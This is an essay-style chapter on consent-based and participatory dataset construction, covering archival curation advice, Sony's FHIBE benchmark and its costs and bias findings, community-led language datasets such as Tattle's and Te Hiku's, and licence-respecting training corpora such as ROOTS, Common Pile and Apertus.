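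## Building datasets slowly and for a stated context

Disclosure lets outsiders judge a dataset after its makers have chosen what to keep. Other proposals would change how makers choose. Teams would decide what a dataset is for before collecting anything, involve the people it describes, and accept that this takes longer. For years these were mostly recommendations, but several teams have now tried them and reported the results.

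### Advice from archivists and dataset creators

*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) takes archives as its model because archivists have spent much longer than computer scientists collecting records of people's lives. It places collection methods on a scale from "laissez-faire" collection, such as crawling the web with little supervision, to collection in which trained curators select everything under a written policy. Jo and Gebru don't think any point on the scale is right for every project.

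Their example of a curated archive, based on an interview with archivists at the Hoover archives in Stanford, has four stages:

1. A committee writes a mission statement that names the topics the archive exists to document.
2. A collection policy sets out what the archive will and won't take, and where staff should look for it.
3. Curators appraise each possible acquisition. They ask whether it fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its origin is authentic and what value it will have for future users.
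4. Staff index the material, and may discard documents that are irrelevant or too private.

Archivists record these decisions, and those who break their profession's code of ethics can lose their membership of its associations.

Many makers of language datasets start with text that is easy to obtain, but a team can instead start with a mission and look for text that serves it. Jo and Gebru illustrate the difference with WebText, the eight million Reddit-linked documents on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They first draft a mission statement for WebText as it is, which says that the dataset is for research on language models and not for commercial use. They then outline a complementary dataset of English from Americans who seldom write online. Its staff would seek out older people and residents of rural areas and immigrant neighbourhoods, borrow from community archives, and record interviews.

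This would be slow. Spending one minute on each of WebText's documents would take about 133,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 67 people. But archivists appraise whole collections before they look at individual papers, and a dataset team could appraise websites the same way. Jo and Gebru concede that full-time staff and careful records are expensive, and suggest that institutions share the cost through consortia, as libraries do. Library consortia have had their own problems, including bureaucracy and unequal power between rich and poor members.

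Jo and Gebru also concede that selective collecting gives curators a lot of power. Archives, for example, concentrated on governments and elites until the 1960s. A mission statement doesn't prevent this kind of bias, but it lets outsiders see what the collectors were trying to do.

Scheuerman and colleagues ended their 2021 study with suggestions in the same spirit, asking makers to give care, context and positionality a place in the routine work of building a dataset. More practical advice comes from Orr and Crawford (2024), in *Building Better Datasets*, who drew seven recommendations from their interviews with dataset creators:

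1. Collect varied data and audit it. The makers of the IKEA furniture dataset found that standard software for tracking body position did worse on women, who were only a quarter of the participants.
2. Check quality by hand. The makers of WorldStrat, a set of satellite images, found black bars across some pictures by looking at them.
3. Start early and expect to redo the work.
4. Document the dataset's limits, and keep doing so after release. One creator warned that reviewers copy admitted flaws into their reasons for rejecting a paper.
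5. Say who the dataset is for, and try to prevent harmful uses. One team never released its satellite images of destroyed villages and refugee camps in Darfur, because armed groups might have used them.
6. Treat privacy and consent as more than legal requirements.
7. Make the dataset you need instead of adapting whatever is online.

The advice is credible because much of it comes from people describing their own mistakes, but nobody has tested whether teams that follow it make better datasets. A team could also follow most of it and still scrape the web, since it can audit, check and document scraped pictures without asking anyone's permission. Taking consent seriously, or making data from scratch, would change where the pictures come from.

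### Sony's attempt to follow the advice

The fullest test of such recommendations is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, which Sony AI released in November 2025. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Its one stated purpose is to test whether computer-vision software works equally well for different people. Several researchers who had criticised other datasets, including Scheuerman, Hutiri and Zhao, helped make FHIBE.

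Sony hired companies that recruit people online, which had to pay at least the local minimum wage. The median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times that. Everyone in the pictures signed a consent form designed to comply with European data protection law, and an outside ethics board approved the project before collection started. Participants reported their own pronouns and ancestry, so no annotator had to guess their gender or race. Where several annotators did the same task, Sony published each annotator's answer instead of a merged label. Software painted over bystanders and details such as number plates, and people then checked every picture.

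Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony has arranged to process requests within 30 days. Sony replaces the pictures and emails all registered users, who have agreed to delete the old version. It can at least reach the people who hold copies, which is seldom possible once a scraped dataset is in circulation. But Sony can't make sure they comply, and withdrawal doesn't affect software that people have already developed with the data.

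Almost two-thirds of the photographs that Sony paid for never reached the dataset.

| Photographs | Number |
|---|---|
| Delivered by three companies | 28,703 |
| Rejected for poor quality or for breaking the instructions | 6,868 |
| Rejected for problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Rejected because the sender might not be the person pictured | 3,848 |
| Left out for other reasons, such as balancing the groups (by subtraction) | about 1,800 |
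| Released | 10,318 |

The suspected fraud resulted partly from the project's good intentions. Recruiters paid more for hard-to-find participants, such as older people, and wages differed by region, so some participants had a reason to send in a stranger's photograph. The pictures the team removed as suspicious were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. The team then searched the web for pictures of 400 of the 2,017 remaining people and found pictures of 14. At that rate, about 57 of the others would also have pictures online. Some people may have posted the pictures themselves, but a signed form evidently does not fully prove consent.

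Unlike most image datasets, FHIBE has more pictures from Africa (44.7%) than from Europe and North America combined (10.4%). But only 0.3% come from the poorest group of countries, and participants had to pass a short English test. Residents of mainland China and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington could not take part, presumably because of local laws on personal data.

### What the photographs revealed

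Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test specialised software for eight tasks, such as finding faces, as well as two more general models, CLIP and BLIP-2. The specialised software tended to do best on people who were young, lighter-skinned or of Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were older, darker-skinned or of African ancestry. But the pattern varied a good deal, and the ranking of the groups was quite different for two of the face detectors.

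The detailed labels are most useful for finding causes:

- Software that checks whether two photographs show the same person was less accurate for people who use "she". The team traced this to their greater variety of hairstyles. A developer could therefore train the software to cope with changing hair, instead of collecting more women's faces.
- Software that outlines the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because it handled grey and white facial hair badly.
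- Software that finds people in pictures was more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE, but for lighter skin on FACET, an earlier dataset. With one detector, the difference disappeared among FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body. The two datasets may therefore disagree because of how people were posing.

The disagreement with FACET is a strong argument for careful annotation. A much larger dataset without pose labels would have measured the gap more precisely but made its cause no clearer.

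CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people who use "he" but only 38% of those who use "she", as if men were the default. When asked what somebody's job was, BLIP-2 sometimes answered "drug dealer" or "thief". When asked what crime a person had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry. Both models are several years old, so these results are weak evidence about current assistants.

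FHIBE's small size limits what it can show about small groups. Dividing its people by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone produces 1,234 groups, and half of these have nine pictures or fewer. A model that fails on 10% of pictures, whoever is in them, would make no mistakes on a set of nine pictures 39% of the time and two or more mistakes 23% of the time. One group could therefore show no errors and another an error rate of at least 22% by chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors often mistake this kind of noise for bias.

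When Xiang and colleagues looked for the best- and worst-served groups, they reduced the risk of false positives by using only groups of at least ten people and dividing the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Thirty groups make 435 pairs, for example, so a difference would count as significant only if its p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance) was below about 0.0001. They could easily have missed moderate but real gaps with a threshold this strict.

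The pictures are also easier for models than those from the web. People mostly stand in the centre of the frame, close to the camera, and many models scored higher on FHIBE than on scraped test sets. On the Vendi Score, which measures variety, FHIBE gets 70 and FACET gets 94. The two earlier consent-based collections that the team measured get only 29 and 42, so consent doesn't determine how varied a collection is.

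### What consent costs

Collecting the 28,703 photographs cost nearly $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total of about $758,500, or $73.50 for each photograph released, doesn't include the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years. If they averaged six months each at $200,000 a year (both invented figures), their time would have cost another $2.5 million.

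The table shows what a collection of a million pictures and one the size of LAION-5B would cost at three different prices per picture. GeoDE, the collection of household objects from six world regions, cost $1.08 a picture, again excluding researchers' time.

| Price per picture | One million pictures | 5.85 billion pictures |
|---|---|---|
| FHIBE, all reported costs ($73.50) | $74 million | $430 billion |
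| FHIBE, collection only ($29.90) | $30 million | $175 billion |
| GeoDE ($1.08) | $1.1 million | $6.3 billion |

The figure of $430 billion is too high for a training set. FHIBE is a test set, and much of its budget went on accuracy that a training set can do without. Annotators marked 33 points on each body and outlined 28 kinds of region, such as an arm or a piece of jewellery, whereas LAION took the captions that web pages already had. A few wrong labels can ruin a comparison between small groups, but a model can learn from millions of examples even if some are mislabelled. Legal and software costs also wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of pictures, and many training pictures don't need to show a person.

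Collecting on LAION's scale would be hard because of the number of participants needed, as well as the cost. At FHIBE's average of six pictures for each main participant, 5.85 billion pictures would require about 975 million people. But at GeoDE's price, a million pictures, nearly as many as in the ImageNet contest's training set, would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a year.

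### Datasets that communities help to make

FHIBE's participants agreed to a purpose that Sony had already chosen. Some other projects give contributors a say in the purpose, the categories or the terms of use.

Language projects have gone furthest with this approach. Masakhane is a network of researchers who develop technology for African languages. In 2021 its members released MasakhaNER, a dataset of news text in ten African languages, with the names of people, places and organisations marked by native speakers. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media asked people to record themselves reading Māori phrases. About 2,500 people supplied some 310 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition software. People may readily donate data to an organisation they trust, while a company would have to pay for it.

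Te Hiku releases data under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, and expects any use to benefit Māori. The Esethu licence from South Africa, which covers a collection of isiXhosa speech, has similar aims. In *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026) explain that communities write such licences to keep authority over their languages and to deter companies from taking data without giving anything back. Ordinary open licences, which date from before the current AI boom, haven't prevented this.

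Chandhiramowuli and colleagues mainly study Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds datasets about online abuse with people who have experienced it or work with victims. One dataset lists more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. It records how severe each slur is, whether people use it casually and what makes it harmful, whereas the list behind C4's filter contains only words. A developer could use these details to treat a threat differently from a joke between friends.

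Tattle's other dataset tests whether chatbots respond safely in Hindi. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with news articles about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Journalists, activists and researchers labelled harmful reporting, such as blaming the victim, and good reporting, such as explaining the wider problem.

| | Tattle's Hindi safety test | Labelled news about feminicide |
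|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 23 people, including social workers, journalists and psychologists | 79 people from 35 countries |
| What the organisers decided | The first topic (hate) and, in practice, most questions about the dataset's future | The subject and the first draft of the categories |
| What participants decided or changed | Chose the second topic, sex-related crimes, and argued for widening it to sexual violence | Added categories, such as grammar that excuses the killer, and supplied articles from their own regions |
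| Pay | About $13.50 an hour, roughly ten times the industry rate in India, plus a later top-up | $60 for a preparatory meeting and a workshop, with more for leading groups or labelling at home |
| What they produced | Test prompts, out of 2,000 that the funder had commissioned | A revised set of categories and, after the workshops, about 430 sets of labels by 28 people |

Discussion changed the categories in ways that a vote on fixed labels couldn't have. In the feminicide project, the organisers had translated "passionate outburst", an example of sensational language, into Spanish as "crimen pasional". Spanish speakers pointed out that people have long used that phrase to excuse such killings. Participants also disagreed about whether an article should give the exact location of a crime, because norms differ between countries. So the researchers held separate workshops in Spanish and English,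 which made the discussions more specific but moved the project away from a single shared set of categories.

Tattle wanted contributors to help decide who could use its data and on what terms, but most of them thought that was Tattle's job. This complicates critics' worry that organisers of participatory projects consult people for show and keep the power themselves. Several contributors preferred to give the data to social media companies free if it might help. One said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option". Some of the journalists had faced physical violence and didn't see online abuse as their most serious problem.

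Participation can be more than a token gesture even when people leave some decisions to the organisers. It matters more whether they changed anything, and in both projects they did. It's less clear whether they could have stopped either project. Both accounts come from people who helped run the projects, and they are better evidence about how people worked together than about whether the resulting software is good.

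"Reparative" is a higher standard than participation. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues take the term from the philosopher Margaret Walker, who argues that people who have done wrong must acknowledge it and become answerable to those they harmed. A good list of slurs doesn't achieve that by itself, because a platform can use it and still ignore complaints. This is a fair point about justice, but a filter that catches more threats would be worth having even if the platform never apologised.

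Tattle's approach costs less than its reputation suggests. Paying all 23 people to attend all six workshops would have cost about $4,200, or $2.10 for each of the 2,000 prompts, excluding staff time and the counselling Tattle offered. Even so, Tattle learned that its funder regarded the project as a pilot and was unlikely to pay for larger datasets made this way. Companies that bid for such work usually compete by offering very low rates.

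### Keeping some of these values at large scale

Text collections with trillions of words are too large to discuss in workshops, so the makers of some of them have tried to keep only one or two of the critics' values.

BigScience, an international collaboration of volunteer researchers, published the ROOTS corpus in 2022. Participants chose the sources of about 62% of the text, and the rest came from a web crawl. Fluent speakers helped set the filters for each language. In 2025, a group led by the non-profit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, which contains only public-domain or openly licensed text.

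The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, trained it on web text but respected websites' refusals to be crawled for AI. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* that they checked which sites were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites' pages from older crawls too. For example, if a newspaper first blocked the crawlers in 2024, they also removed its articles from a 2016 crawl.

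| Collection | Size | Models trained on it | Result against comparable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS | 1.6 terabytes, 46 human and 13 programming languages | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | About level with the original GPT-3 on English tests, behind Meta's OPT |
| Common Pile | 8 terabytes from 30 sources | Comma, 7 billion parameters | Competitive with Meta's first two Llama models of that size |
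| Apertus training data | 15 trillion tokens, 1,811 languages | Apertus, 8 and 70 billion parameters | Among the best fully open models on multilingual tests, and ahead of some that keep their data secret |

These results show that a team can respect licences or refusals and still train a useful general model. They don't show that the same methods would match the leading commercial models, since the comparisons are with open or older ones. BLOOM's weaker English scores aren't good evidence against letting speakers choose sources either, because its makers deliberately spread its training over many languages and used a different training method from OPT's.

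Each team also left out something critics care about. Open licences and crawler rules are only substitutes for consent, and the Apertus team took the absence of an objection as permission. About 40% of the Apertus data is in languages other than English, but the speakers of those 1,811 languages didn't select it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reduced one risk to writers by using a training method that discourages a model from memorising passages. They found that it prevented word-for-word copying even of text the model had seen 128 times.

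Respect for licences can conflict with respect for communities. Apertus' developers excluded datasets without permissive licences from the later stages of training. If a community restricts the use of its recordings or texts to protect its language, the most scrupulous developers may leave that material out, while less scrupulous ones take it anyway.

### Where slow construction works

The best evidence for building datasets slowly concerns test data. A few thousand examples can be enough for a test, many developers can share them, and a mistake in them misleads everyone who relies on the scores. Tests with FHIBE revealed causes of unequal performance that tests with bigger datasets had missed, and FHIBE cost less than many companies spend on one training run.

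Sony's ownership of FHIBE makes that benefit less secure. Sony paid for the dataset and sets the rules for its use. Anyone who accepts the rules can download it for free and check the published results, so Sony's sponsorship is a weak reason to distrust the findings. The rules are a bigger problem. Hutiri and Hoag explain that nobody may use FHIBE to train ordinary AI systems, or to evaluate tools for law enforcement, emotion recognition and some high-risk purposes in areas such as immigration. These restrictions protect participants from helping to improve systems they might object to, but they also prevent independent researchers from using FHIBE to test whether police software fails more often on darker-skinned people, where errors could do the most harm.

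Slow construction also suits data that depends on knowledge few people have. A web crawl could have given Tattle a list of Hindi slurs, but not a reliable account of which ones people use casually and which they use as threats. For a language with little text or speech online, there may be no quick alternative. Te Hiku had to ask Māori speakers for recordings because nobody had a suitable collection to scrape.

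No project has yet shown that a team training a large general-purpose model can obtain consent from everyone whose words or pictures it uses. A developer can still combine the methods by training on openly licensed text, or on web text that excludes sites that have opted out, and then adapting and testing the model on smaller datasets collected with consent. Apertus' developers partly did this by adding data for Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, in the later stages of training.
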